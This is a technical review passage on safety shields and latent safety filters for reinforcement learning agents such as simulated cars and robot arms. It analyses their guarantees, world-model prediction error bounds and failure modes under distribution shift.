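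The equilibrium policy is harder to construct when the resting state is unstable, as it is for a cart with a pole balanced on top. Bastani uses a simple feedback controller and looks for a function L(x) that never increases while the controller is acting in the region where L(x) ≤ c. A state that starts in this region therefore stays in it, so the region is invariant. The algorithm that proves this needs polynomial equations of motion. When the equations are not polynomial, Bastani substitutes a polynomial approximation and acknowledges that the guarantee then no longer strictly holds. The cart demonstration uses a fifth-degree approximation, even though the dynamics are fully known.

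In the experiment, the cart has to roll to the right while the pole stays within 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) of upright. Bastani trained the task policy on 200-step runs, and it was safe at that length without a shield. On 1,000-step runs, the unshielded policy was almost never in a safe state, while the shielded policy stayed safe in all 100 test runs. On the 200-step runs, the shielded cart covered less distance than the unshielded one. When Bastani removed the recovery policy, the cart hardly moved, because it could never leave the invariant set.

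### Random disturbances

Li and Bastani (2019), in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, add noise to every step, so that

x_{k+1} = f(x_k, a_k) + w_k,

where w_k is a random disturbance that averages zero and has a known distribution. A single simulation of the backup policy now proves little, because the real run will turn out differently. The robust shield simulates the backup policy many times and fits a box around the simulated states at each time step. Together, the boxes form a tube around the planned path. The shield accepts the action only if the whole tube lies within the safe states and the last box lies within the invariant set. The backup policy also changes. It plans a path to a resting point and adjusts its actions at every step to stay close to that path.

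The real system may leave a box by chance, with probability ε, or the sampled runs may be unrepresentative and make the box too small, with probability δ. For four state variables and ε = δ = 0.01, Li and Bastani's formula requires about 600,000 simulated runs for one check. They used 1,500, which by the same formula raises ε to about 0.16 at each step. They also computed the boxes once, from a fixed starting state, and reused them everywhere. They acknowledge that these shortcuts break the guarantee.

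Even without shortcuts, the theorem is weaker than the original. Under it, if the current state is recoverable with high probability, the next state very probably is too. It does not cover a run of unlimited length, because at every step there is a small chance of a disturbance large enough to push the system into an unsafe state.

The experiments used the cart and two simulated particles that have to reach a goal among obstacles. Plain model predictive shielding, whose check ignores noise, was only slightly safer than no shield. The robust version had no violations in 50 scenarios with three random seeds each, which is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 2% per task. In the hardest task, the probability of reaching the goal was about 20% lower than with the unshielded policy.

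Li and Bastani suggest that the noise term can also stand for errors in the model. This fits the braking example poorly, because noise that makes the brakes slightly stronger at one moment and weaker at the next largely cancels out over a two-second stop, while a model that overestimates the brakes by 10% is wrong in the same direction at every step. A shield can allow for this error by assuming the weakest plausible brakes. At 4.5 m/s², the shield would require 11.1 m, which causes false blocks between 10 m and 11.1 m but is safe as long as the real brakes are no weaker. This bound is hard to know, and recovery shields based on Gaussian processes are meant to estimate it from data.

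### A better way out than stopping

A car that brakes in front of every obstacle is safe but gets nowhere, the same conflict that AMBS ran into in Safety Gym. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, let a planner choose the recovery action. When the shield rejects a proposal, the planner searches for the sequence of n further actions that maximises

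R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + … + γ^(n−1) R(s_{n−1}, a_{n−1}) + γ^n Q(s_n, a_n).

R is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and Q is the task policy's estimate of the return after the plan ends. The plan may pass only through recoverable states. The robot takes the first action of the plan and repeats the process at the next step.

The original backup policy moves the robot only when the planner finds no plan, but it still determines which states are recoverable. The planner's first action also leads to a recoverable state, so the induction still holds. The planner can steer around an obstacle as long as the robot could brake safely at every point along the way.

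During training, the algorithm records each rejected action with a large penalty and each planned action with the reward it earned. The task policy can then learn the way around from the planner, and the planner gets better estimates of Q. Banerjee and colleagues also prove a bound on the return the agent loses by taking the recovery action instead of the best action. With unlimited search, the loss shrinks in proportion to γ^n as the plan gets longer.

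The tests covered 13 simulated tasks, eight of them with moving obstacles. On those eight, the dynamic shield intervened an average of about 21 times per episode, compared with about 90 for plain model predictive shielding. (These averages are calculated from the task-by-task results. The paper's text gives 24.7 and 124.1, which don't match those results.) In the hardest task, the goal lies behind two thick rotating walls, each with a small gap. For a robot that could accelerate in any direction, adding the planner reduced interventions from 240 to 24 per episode and raised the final return from −0.9 to 13.0. On easier tasks the planner made little difference.

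With the plain shield, interventions often became more frequent during training because the task policy learned to head straight for the goal, even though the shield kept blocking that route. Three methods that build safety into the training objective instead of using a shield did even worse. None had a positive average return on any task with moving obstacles, because the agents learned to avoid the goal as well as the obstacles.

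The planner took 0.4 seconds per step in unoptimised code, and a car at 10 m/s travels 4 m in that time. It also needs a perfect deterministic model, because model errors can affect both the choice of a plan and the test of whether its states are recoverable.

### A safety value learned in latent space

Braking is an obvious backup policy for a car, but it is less clear what a robot arm should do after lifting an open bag of sweets by the wrong end, when nobody has equations for how the sweets will slide. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, learn both a backup policy and a test for whether it can still prevent failure.

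Their method builds on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a technique from control theory for finding the states from which failure is unavoidable. It starts with a margin function ℓ(s), which is negative if state s is a failure and positive if it isn't. The safety value V(s) is the lowest margin the system will reach from s onwards if it always takes the safest action. It satisfies the safety Bellman equation

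V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }.

Here f(s, a) is the next state after taking action a in state s. The maximum selects the safest action, and the minimum keeps the lowest margin along the trajectory. If V(s) is negative, no sequence of actions can prevent failure.

For the car, let ℓ be the distance to the wall, negative beyond it. If the car can only brake, V is the distance that remains after a full stop. At 10 m/s and 9.5 m from the wall, the true value is −0.5, so a crash is certain. If the model overestimates the braking as 5.5 m/s², the calculated value is +0.4. The equation makes it unnecessary to simulate the stop before every action, but an error in the modelled braking still makes V wrong.

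Nakamura and colleagues replace the state with the latent state z of a world model, and the dynamics with the model's predictions. For the margin, they train a failure classifier ℓ_μ on images that people or a simulator have labelled safe or unsafe. The training loss is zero once every safe image scores above a small positive number δ and every unsafe one below −δ. The equation becomes

V(z) = (1 − γ) · ℓ_μ(z) + γ · min{ ℓ_μ(z), max over a of E[V(z′)] },

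where z′ is the predicted next latent state, E is the average over the model's random predictions, and γ is a discount factor below 1. Discounting ensures that repeated updates converge to a single solution.

Both changes can make V too optimistic. Suppose an action leads to a state with value 1 nine times out of ten and to a state with value −1 once. The average is 0.8, so the action looks safe despite a 10% chance of making failure certain. Nakamura and colleagues mention using the worst of several predictions instead of the average. Discounting gives less weight to distant failures. If γ is 0.99 and the margin is 1 before the failure and −1 from then on, a state from which failure is certain in 70 steps has a value slightly above zero.

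The latent state has hundreds of dimensions, too many to solve the equation exactly. Instead, reinforcement learning on rollouts in the world model trains an approximation of V and a safety policy meant to keep V high. In one experiment, each rollout starts from a real observation and lasts 25 steps, to keep the predictions from drifting too far from the data. Unlike the safety critics in AMBS, V estimates how safe the system could remain if it acted as safely as possible. Training does not involve the task policy, so the same filter works for any policy or for a human operator.

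At run time, the filter simulates the proposed action for one step. If V(z′) is above a threshold ε, the filter accepts the action. Otherwise, it executes the safety policy's action. In theory ε could be zero, but a positive threshold leaves some room for error and delay, so Nakamura and colleagues used 0.4 in a simulated manipulation task and 0.3 on a real robot.

### From a simulated car to a bag of sweets

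The first experiment used a simulated car that drives at a constant speed and must steer around a circular obstacle. Nakamura and colleagues could count the filter's mistakes because it is known exactly which states are safe in this problem. The filter saw only an image and the car's heading. It wrongly classified 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe, and its overall accuracy was close to that of a filter trained on the true state. In tests from 250 starting states where the car could avoid the obstacle, the safety policy succeeded in 240, compared with 246 for the policy trained on the true state.

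They also trained a world model on data in which the car never turned right. The filter then treated states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a collision. In this case, the missing data caused false blocks because the model lacked an escape route.

In the second experiment, a simulated robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks. In one recorded failure, V became negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected nothing until step 28, when they had fallen. The task policy, which had learned with a penalty for knocking blocks over, knocked them over in 36% of runs. The filter reduced this to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%. There were 18 failures in 50 runs without the filter and 10 in 50 with it, so chance may account for part of the difference.

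A rival filter, which used a critic to estimate the probability of a violation, was hard to tune. At a threshold of 0.1, 28% of runs had violations and 4% were unfinished. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 reduced violations only to 22% of runs and left 70% unfinished.

The third experiment used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model on 1,300 recordings, of which 1,000 showed random movements, 150 careful lifts and 150 spills. They then trained a task policy on demonstrations with bags they had secretly sealed on the inside, so it learned to lift the bag by the closed end. Without the filter, this policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 attempts, often most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled in four, and three of those spills were a single Skittle. A good policy, which lifted the bag by the middle, performed the same with and without the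 filter.

The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer. With one kind, it intervened before the spill but too late to prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder recognised the new bags as similar to the old ones, while the model still predicted how the old ones would behave. If so, this is another case of the braking error, in which something looks familiar but doesn't behave as the model predicts. UNISafe, a later filter, also estimates the world model's uncertainty.

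### Constraints given as a picture

A latent filter learns V for one definition of failure, so a new constraint requires retraining. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the constraint at run time with an image of the unwanted outcome, such as sweets in a particular part of a table.

The encoder turns this image into a latent state z_c. A small additional network, the projector, takes z_c and the current state z and extracts the features of each that matter for failure. The margin is the negative of the similarity between the two sets of features, so it falls as the scene comes to resemble the image. During training, AnySafe draws random images from the world model's data and treats each as the constraint, which produces a value V(z; z_c) that works for many constraints.

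The user still needs a threshold for how similar is too similar. Agrawal and colleagues set it by conformal prediction, a statistical method that chooses a cutoff from labelled examples. Given pairs of images that count as the same failure, the method sets the threshold so that a new such pair will be recognised with probability at least 1 − α. A smaller α makes the filter keep a greater distance. The guarantee covers only the similarity measure. AnySafe applies the same threshold to V, which is valid if V is exact, and Agrawal and colleagues assume that V's errors are marginal.

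On the simulated car, AnySafe labeled 8.2% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 4.1% for a filter trained on a single constraint. Most of this increase seems to come from replacing the classifier with a similarity score, because a single-constraint filter that used such a score labeled 8.0% of unsafe states as safe. Without the projector, AnySafe's rate rose to 48%.

Agrawal and colleagues had a real robot sweep sweets across a table, replaying 30 recorded movements towards regions that the user had marked as forbidden. With AnySafe, fewer than 2% of the recorded states were closer to the forbidden region than the threshold allowed. Three separate filters, each trained for a fixed region, failed to cover arbitrary constraints; when the picture showed a spot between two of these regions, only AnySafe detected a problem. However, AnySafe can adapt only to images that the world model saw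 in training, and the projector needs detailed labels of object positions.

### Checking a policy or trusting a value

Model predictive shielding supports each decision with a simulated path that ends in the invariant set. Engineers can inspect that path and test the backup policy separately, for example by measuring the car's stopping distance on a wet road. If the simulation is accurate, a mediocre backup policy makes the shield block some safe actions but does not make it approve unsafe ones.

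A learned safety value V is a single number, so if V is 0.6, the filter accepts the action without identifying a manoeuvre that would keep the system safe. Such a manoeuvre may not exist, or it may exist but the safety policy may fail to find it, as happened from 10 of the 250 starting states in the car experiment. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation has no formal assurances, because errors in the world model, the classifier and the value can combine.

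The learned value can be used for tasks that are hard to model by hand. To use model predictive shielding for the bag of sweets, a designer needs a recovery policy, an invariant set and a model of how the sweets slide. The latent filter needs recordings and labels instead. It also simulates only one step before each action, while the shield on Bastani's cart simulates up to 100, and each of those steps can add error if the model is learned.

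One could combine the two methods by simulating the learned safety policy until the system comes to rest, instead of relying on V. This would reveal when the safety policy fails to find an escape, at least where the simulation is accurate, but it would not reveal errors in the world model. For example, if the simulated car brakes at 5.5 m/s², it stops short of the wall with either method.

### While the backup policy is still learning

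Bastani's proof takes the backup policy as given. AMBS and its successor RECREG learn the backup policy alongside the task policy, so it may be unreliable early in training. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that RECREG keeps the risk of a whole run below its limit if the backup policy is already safe enough from every starting state and the shield correctly estimates the risk of taking the proposed action and then switching to the backup policy.

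As with Bastani's shield, a poor backup policy mainly causes false blocks, which become rarer as the policy improves. Errors in the shield's risk estimate cause false passes. If the backup policy cannot yet keep the system safe from the start, rejecting an action may not help, because the replacement may be just as dangerous.

How soon the proof applies depends on what the designer knows. With exact transition probabilities, RECREG computes the best backup policy in advance and meets its limit from the first training step. When it has to estimate the probabilities, the guarantee begins only after the agent has tried every action in every state a number of times on the order of

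(H / ε′)² · |S| · log(|A| · |S| / δ),

where H is the number of steps within which danger must show itself, ε′ the error allowed in the risk estimate, |S| and |A| the numbers of states and actions, and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. For a grid of 100 cells with H = 10 and ε′ = 0.001, this comes to at least ten billion tries of each action in each cell, before constants and the logarithm. The count includes the unsafe actions, so the agent must take the very risks that the shield exists to prevent before the proof protects it. A third version learns the risk directly, without a model, and its guarantee holds only once learning has converged.

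The small-scale results are better than this bound suggests. In grid worlds and control tasks, RECREG met its safety target in almost all cases, missing it mainly in the larger environments. However, these figures cover only the last 100 episodes of training, when the backup policy has had time to improve.

If the shield lets through an unsafe action early in training and that action earns a high reward, the task policy learns to prefer it and may keep proposing it after the shield has learned to block it. RECREG counters this by setting the value of a rejected action to zero when training the task policy. Since its proof assumes that rewards are never negative, zero is the lowest possible value, and the policy comes to favour actions that the shield accepts. Recovery RL, an earlier method that also learns a task policy and a recovery policy, instead treats the proposed action as if the agent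 had carried it out. Goodall and Belardinelli argue that this does not solve the problem.

They also tested the DreamerV3 version of RECREG on Seaquest, with five training runs for each method. It scored higher than AMBS and a Lagrangian version of DreamerV3, and its violation rate was low. One of the two rules, taken from the earlier AMBS tests, largely describes good play, so even DreamerV3 without a safety constraint rarely broke it. The other rule, that the submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, is a better test of the shield because it doesn't follow from playing well.

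## How prediction error weakens the guarantee as the look-ahead grows

Like RECREG, AMBS depends on a correct estimate of each action's risk. It accepts an action if at least 99% of 512 rollouts are safe. Three kinds of error can make this share differ from the true probability of staying safe:

- **Sampling error** comes from using a limited number of rollouts. If 2% of the futures in the world model contain a violation, a batch of 512 rollouts may contain 6 of them, or 15, instead of the expected ten.
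- **Transition error** means that the model has the wrong probabilities for what happens next. A real car might skid on one icy corner in ten, while the simulated car skids on one in fifty.
- **Label error** means that the model simulates the right future, but the cost head misjudges it. If the head doesn't recognise a new type of enemy in Seaquest, it marks a rollout as safe even though the enemy rams the submarine.

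More rollouts reduce only the sampling error. With enough of them, the share of safe rollouts converges to the probability implied by the model and its cost head, which may be far from the true probability. If the cost head always fails to detect a new enemy, the agent will look as safe with a million rollouts as with 512.

### How many rollouts are enough

Let p be the true probability that the agent stays safe for n steps, q the same probability in the world model, and q̂ the share of safe rollouts. Then

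|q̂ − p| ≤ |q̂ − q| + |q − p|.

The first term on the right is the sampling error and the second is the transition error. To keep the total within the margin ε, Goodall and Belardinelli allow each error at most ε/2. They assume the labels are correct.

The sampling error follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent random outcomes. For m rollouts,

P(|q̂ − q| ≥ ε/2) ≤ 2 · exp(−mε²/2).

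With ε = 0.09 and 512 rollouts, the right-hand side is about 0.25, so the bound allows the estimate to miss its target in up to one check out of four. Lowering the right-hand side to 0.05 takes 911 rollouts. If the model were exact, the sampling error could be as large as the whole margin ε, and 228 rollouts would be enough to reach 0.05.

512 rollouts are much more reliable than Hoeffding's inequality guarantees, because the inequality has to hold for every value of q and is pessimistic when q is close to 1. As long as the transition error stays within its half of the margin, a false pass requires q to be below 0.945. The model then predicts a violation in at least 5.5% of futures, or about 28 in 512 rollouts, but the shield accepts the action only if it finds five or fewer. The chance of that is less than one in ten million. Sampling error is also much easier to reduce than transition error.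 Even under the pessimistic bound, the number of rollouts grows only with the logarithm of the required reliability. To make all of 1,000 successive checks accurate with 95% probability, the shield needs 2,617 rollouts per check.

### From an error in one step to an error over thirty

To measure transition error, Goodall and Belardinelli use the total variation distance between the true distribution P over next states and the predicted distribution Q:

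D(P, Q) = ½ · Σ |P(s) − Q(s)|,

where the sum runs over all possible next states s. This is half the L1 distance, and it equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. Suppose a car really stays in its lane with probability 97%, drifts with 2% and skids with 1%, while the model predicts 98%, 1.5% and 0.5%. The distance is ½ · (0.01 + 0.005 + 0.005) = 0.01.

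By the simulation lemma, if this one-step error is at most α at every state, the model's probability of a violation within a look-ahead of n steps differs from the true probability by at most nα.

To see why, we can run the real system and the model side by side from the same state, linking their random draws so that they agree as often as possible. Whenever they are in the same state, the chance that they move to different next states is at most α, so the chance that they separate within n steps is at most nα. If they don't separate, the two runs are identical, so either both contain a violation or neither does.

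The bound is almost tight. If each step carries a 0.15% chance of a crash that the model does not account for, the true risk over 30 steps is 4.4 percentage points higher than the predicted risk, and the bound nα is 4.5 percentage points.

Half of ε is 0.045, so with n = 30 the model may have an error of at most

α = 0.045 / 30 = 0.0015

at every state. Even if the transition error could use the whole margin, the limit would only rise to 0.003.

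Goodall and Belardinelli's 2023 theorem sets the limit at ε/n, which is also 0.003, even though it reserves half the margin for sampling. The limit is the same despite this reserve because of a mistake in the appendix. The appendix defines total variation with a factor of ½, and a lemma correctly bounds the distance between the two state distributions after t steps by tα. The main proof then applies this bound to the sum without the ½, which can be twice as large as the bound.

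The same proof also compares the average time the two systems spend in each state, which isn't enough to compare their violation probabilities. Suppose system A breaks the rule at exactly one of two steps, chosen at random, while system B breaks it at both steps in half of its runs and at neither step in the rest. At each step, both systems have a 50% chance of breaking the rule, but every run of A contains a violation, compared with half the runs of B. The side-by-side argument avoids this problem because it compares whole runs. It gives a limit of ε/(2n), and the theorem holds with that correction.

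The margin would also have to cover label error. If the cost head mislabels a simulated state with probability at most β at each step, it can change the estimate by up to nβ. The head is trained on latent states encoded from real images, but during a rollout it receives predicted states, so a transition error can also cause a label error.

The horizon matters even more for a shield that adds up costs than for one that checks whether any step breaks the rule. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives error bounds for summed rewards that also apply to summed costs. The reward model's contribution to the error grows in proportion to the horizon. The simulated state is further off at each later step, and every step adds to the sum, so the transition model's contribution can grow with the square of the horizon, quadrupling when the horizon doubles.

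### What a limit of 0.0015 demands

For a model that estimates transition probabilities by counting, Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the error at a state is at most α with probability 1 − δ if the agent has tried each relevant action there at least

(|S|² / α²) · log(2|A||S| / δ)

times, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. In a grid world, they note, |S| can be replaced by 4, the number of cells the agent can reach in one move. For four actions, α = 0.0015 and δ = 0.05, the formula still requires about 46 million tries of each action in each cell. A sharper inequality would lower this figure, but not to anything practical. Estimating one probability near 50% with a standard error of 0.0015 already takes about 110,000 tries, more than five times the largest sample that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used in their experiments with counted frequencies.

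For continuous states, Goodall and Belardinelli state the condition in terms of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how far a predicted distribution is from the true one. The KL divergence must be at most ε²/(2n²) at every state, which is 0.0000045 with the same settings. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so this condition again guarantees an α of at most ε/(2n) = 0.0015.

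Suppose the next position of a car follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the model has the right σ but puts the centre a small distance d from the true one. The KL divergence is then d²/(2σ²), and the condition becomes d ≤ 0.003σ. If σ is about 10 cm per step, the model has to predict the centre to within 0.3 mm. Researchers have worked out how much data is needed to reach a given accuracy for some families of dynamics, such as linear ones, but no such result is available for the neural network in DreamerV3.

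An agent with a camera has to rely on a latent state instead of the true state. Goodall and Belardinelli show that the model's error about the next true state is no larger than its error about the next latent state, if the latent state keeps everything the history reveals about the true state. DreamerV3's training reduces the KL divergence between the encoder's code and the transition predictor's prediction, which lowers an upper bound on the model's error about the next true state.

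DreamerV3's training pushes the divergence down only so far, because it uses "free bits", a technique that ignores the divergence once it is below a set level. Hafner and colleagues set this level at 1 nat (the natural unit of information), over 200,000 times the limit in the theorem. The measured divergence also doesn't show whether the model meets the limit. In an environment that tosses a fair coin at every step, a perfect predictor gives heads and tails 50% each, while the encoder sees the result in the image, so the divergence is about 0.69 nats although the model has made no mistake. The theorem explains why better predictions should make a better shield, but the training loss doesn't show whether a particular shield has the guarantee.

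### Many checks in one episode

Even if every condition holds, the guarantee covers only the next 30 steps. Take an episode of 33 successive blocks of 30 steps, with a 90% chance of staying safe in each block. This is the lowest probability that AMBS aims to tolerate. The chance of getting through the whole episode without a violation is

0.9³³ ≈ 0.03.

To be 90% safe over all 990 steps, the agent could afford a risk of only 0.32% per block.

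In practice, the margin for error makes AMBS reject actions at a simulated risk of about 1%. If the model were exact and each block carried that risk, the agent would complete 72% of such episodes safely. But the agent benefits from the margin only to the extent that the model's errors don't use it up. Checking the full episode at once wouldn't help much either, because the limit on α falls to 0.000045 when n = 990.

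The theorem also doesn't cover what happens after the shield rejects an action. Goodall and Belardinelli say the agent then stays safe if the backup policy has converged, which is a separate assumption.

### Accurate on average or accurate everywhere

The condition that α is small at every state is the hardest to defend. Goodall and Belardinelli call it "quite strong" and say it may hold only once the agent has explored the whole state space sufficiently.

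*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) points out that a model trained on recorded experience is known to be accurate only on average over that experience. The paper describes an environment where one action leads to a region in which everything the agent does is penalised. The policy that collects the data almost never takes that action, so the region hardly appears in the data and has almost no effect on the training loss. The model can therefore wrongly predict a large reward there.

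A shield's predictions about safety can have the same problem. Suppose a model is perfect in 99.9% of the states in its data and completely wrong in the other 0.1%. Its average error is 0.001, which is below 0.0015. But if those 0.1% are the states at the edge of a cliff, the shield is useless where the agent needs it.

Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that it may be enough to bound the model's error in the safety-relevant part of the state space, rather than everywhere. The side-by-side argument supports this, because it uses only the states that the agent could reach within n steps of the proposed action. If the car is on a motorway, errors in predicting parking don't matter. Errors that confuse one safe outcome with another don't matter either. But someone still has to show that the model is accurate in the remaining states. These include the states just before a crash, and a shield that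 works well makes them rare in the data the agent collects.

Another reply is to settle for an average, but to take it over the states that the deployed policy visits. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, do this for a world model with a finite number of latent states. They train the model on runs of a finished policy, which they also convert into a simpler policy that acts on the latent states. The average transition error L under this simpler policy then limits how far the model's predictions can be from reality. For a discounted probability of reaching an unsafe state, the average difference is at most

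γL / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor and 1/(1 − γ) plays the role of the horizon.

Running the policy gives an estimate of an upper bound on L. The estimate is the average, over all steps, of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the latent state that came next. To keep its error to at most 0.01 with probability 99.5%, the formula requires about 33,400 steps, which is feasible even for a real robot. The estimate doesn't require knowing the true transition probabilities. The method also removes label error by storing the labels in the latent state, though this requires an environment that supplies correct labels.

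Delgrange and colleagues tested the method on five standard control tasks, including balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. In most cases, the estimated transition error L was between 0.2 and 0.6. With L = 0.2 and γ = 0.97, which corresponds to a horizon of about 33 steps, the bound is about 6.5. This is uninformative, since two probabilities can differ by at most 1. To keep the difference below 0.045, L would have to be below about 0.0014, nearly the same as the limit in the AMBS theorem.

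The true errors are probably smaller than the estimates. Like the KL divergence in DreamerV3, the estimate counts randomness as error, so a perfect model of a coin toss would score 0.5. Part of the error also comes from compressing continuous states into a small number of latent ones. With a finer latent space and a better estimator, the bound might become informative. The method lets engineers measure average error under a deployed policy, but the values measured so far are too high to certify a 30-step shield.

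An average also hides errors in rare situations. If an agent spends one step in 10,000 at the edge of a cliff, a model that is always wrong there adds only 0.0001 to L. And the estimate holds only for the policy that produced the runs, whereas a shield often has to evaluate an action that this policy would rarely take.

*Deep SPI*, by Delgrange and colleagues, extends this kind of bound to new policies that stay close to the one that collected the data. The theorem limits the difference in return between the model and the environment, and it would apply to safety if the reward were a penalty for violations. "Close" means that the new policy may not raise the probability of any action by a factor of 1/γ or more, which is about 1.01 when γ = 0.99. If the old policy braked 10% of the time in some state, the new one may brake at most about 10.1% of the time. Policies can change gradually under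 this rule, with fresh data collected at every stage, and this is how the paper's algorithm is meant to work. A shield that suddenly switches from the task policy to the backup policy breaks the rule.

### How far ahead to look

The transition error is at most nα, so a shield can reduce this bound by looking fewer steps ahead. But the shield then misses harm that takes longer to appear, as in the bowling game.

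An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose a proposed action has a 20% probability of leading to a crash, and if it does, the crash has a 10% chance of happening at each step until it occurs. A shield with a horizon of n steps misses the crashes that happen later, which have probability 0.2 · 0.9ⁿ, and its estimate of the risk within the horizon may be wrong by up to nα. With α = 0.0015, the sum of these two terms is smallest at a horizon of 25 steps, where it is about 5%. With α = 0.005, the best horizon is only 14 steps and the sum is 12%. So the best horizon is shorter when the model is less accurate, and even that horizon can leave more risk undetected. The safety critic in AMBS covers steps 16 to 30 without simulating them, but it learns from the same model's rollouts, and the theorem doesn't account for its errors.

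Total variation is a poor measure of prediction error when an environment has little randomness. If a car's next position is certain and the model is off by a millimetre, the true and predicted distributions don't overlap, so total variation is 1, the same as if the model were off by a kilometre. For physical systems, distance in space is often a more useful measure.

The error then grows as the rollout proceeds because each prediction is the input for the next one. After the first step, the model is working from a slightly wrong state, as *SkyJEPA* (2026), a paper on predicting the flight of quadcopters, explains. Let d_h be the distance between the predicted and the true state after h steps. Suppose that the model adds a new error of at most e at each step, and that it enlarges an existing difference between two inputs by a factor of at most L, a constant unrelated to the average error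 above. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) derives

d_{h+1} ≤ L · d_h + e,

which adds up to d_n ≤ e · (1 + L + L² + … + L^{n−1}). With a new error of 1 cm per step, the bound is:

| Growth factor L | Error after 15 steps | Error after 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.9 cm | 9.6 cm |
| 1.0 | 15 cm | 30 cm |
| 1.1 | 32 cm | 164 cm |

When L is below 1, old errors fade and the total levels off. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that without this property long rollouts can amplify small one-step errors very quickly. A shield could allow for the error by keeping the simulated car at least d_n from every obstacle. With L = 0.9 this margin would be about 10 cm, but with L = 1.1 the shield would have to block any route that passes within 1.6 m of an obstacle, and most of the blocked routes would be safe.

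Testing the model on recorded data is not enough to find the factor L, because L must also hold for the states the model predicts, and these may lie outside the data once the rollout has drifted.

Experiments confirm that models with similar accuracy over a few steps can differ greatly in accuracy later. *SmallWorlds* (2025) measured how the errors of four world models changed with rollout length on simple simulated tasks. MoSim's error was relatively low at first but then grew exponentially, while the errors of the other three changed less. On a task with a spinning object, the error fell over time, probably because the object came to rest and became easier to predict. A shield that simulates a car braking to a standstill may benefit from the same effect.

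A model with a flat error curve may still miss violations, though. The researchers suspect that the three steadier models gradually lose information about the particular situation and rely more on general knowledge of how objects move. Such a model might predict a plausible traffic scene after 30 steps, but without the cyclist who was there at the start. Engineers choosing a model for a shield would need to measure how often it predicts violations correctly at each horizon, because the average prediction error doesn't show this.

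Several changes to the model make longer rollouts possible. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside the network at a fixed scale. Because the network predicts the change from one state to the next, this also limits the size of each predicted change. The predicted state's distance from the starting point can therefore grow at most linearly with the number of steps, rather than exponentially, and the paper reports far smaller compounding errors. However, the predicted state can still be wrong while staying within this limit.

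Another approach is to restart predictions from real states as often as possible. *World Models* (2026), a survey, recommends short rollouts that branch off from real states. A shield already starts each check from the latest observation, so an error in one rollout doesn't carry over to the next check. The error can still cause a false pass if the agent needed to act before the next observation arrived.

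The survey also describes hierarchical models, which predict several steps at once. A model that jumps ten steps at a time covers 30 steps in three predictions, so the simulation lemma would allow each prediction an error of 0.015 instead of 0.0015. But predicting ten steps at once is harder, and the shield would also need to detect violations between the jumps. For example, a car could be in its lane at steps 10 and 20 but have hit someone at step 14. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews these and other remedies and finds that several are useful but none eliminates the problem.

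## Situations that the training data or the latent state does not cover

A world model that predicts its training data well can still give a shield wrong predictions in use if the environment changes, the policy moves to new states, or the latent state leaves something out.

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on recordings of a simulated car and then added a slippery zone in which the car moves 1.5 times as fast as in the recordings. A latent safety filter of the type that Nakamura and colleagues designed underestimated how far the car would travel at each step, so it intervened too late and the car hit an obstacle.

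The policy can also lead the agent into situations that the training data does not cover when the environment has not changed. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, trained their filters on data from a ball moved through a maze by random pushes. A planner steering towards a goal may push the ball in the same direction many times in a row, which random pushes rarely do, so the ball can be moving faster when it reaches a corner than it ever was in the data. A policy may also end up in unfamiliar states because the model wrongly predicts high rewards there, but it can reach such states just by getting better at the task.

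The latent state can lack a relevant fact. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, for example, a robot holds a pan of wax over a hotplate. If it watches the wax through an ordinary colour camera, it can't tell how hot the wax is.

The slippery zone and the fast ball are cases of distribution shift, where the model is used in situations that differ from those in its training data. Data from the new situations would help with both. The wax is a different problem, because the robot can overheat it even in the situations it trained on, and more recordings from the same camera would help little.

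### Learning from violations that the shield prevents

Missing data is harder to collect for a shield than for most learned systems, because a working shield prevents the violations that its model has to learn from.

New data also corrects some errors more easily than others. If the model wrongly predicts that a corridor is safe, the agent enters it and the resulting violation becomes training data, which tends to correct the error. If the model wrongly predicts that the corridor is dangerous, the error can last because the shield keeps the agent from collecting the data that would correct it.

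The problem is worst at the start of training. He et al. describe a safety head whose random initial weights happen to label every state unsafe. The shield could then stop the agent from exploring, and the head might never be trained on the states that would correct it. In their algorithm, the random fallback action would keep the agent moving, but every intervention would carry the same penalty, so the task policy could no longer learn from the reward which actions are useful.

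To avoid this, their shield introduction schedule switches the shield on only once the model's error in predicting violations stops falling. In the grid world, the first 10 episodes, of 500 steps each, ran without a shield. The shield was then on in every third episode, in every second episode after episode 20, and in every episode after episode 30. The agent therefore spent more than two thirds of the first 30 episodes without a shield. The share of unsafe rollouts that the shield tolerated also fell during training, from 0.5 to 0.125 (the paper's list of settings gives 0.15). For the car on the cliff road, the shield came on after 60 short episodes, 50 of which used random actions.

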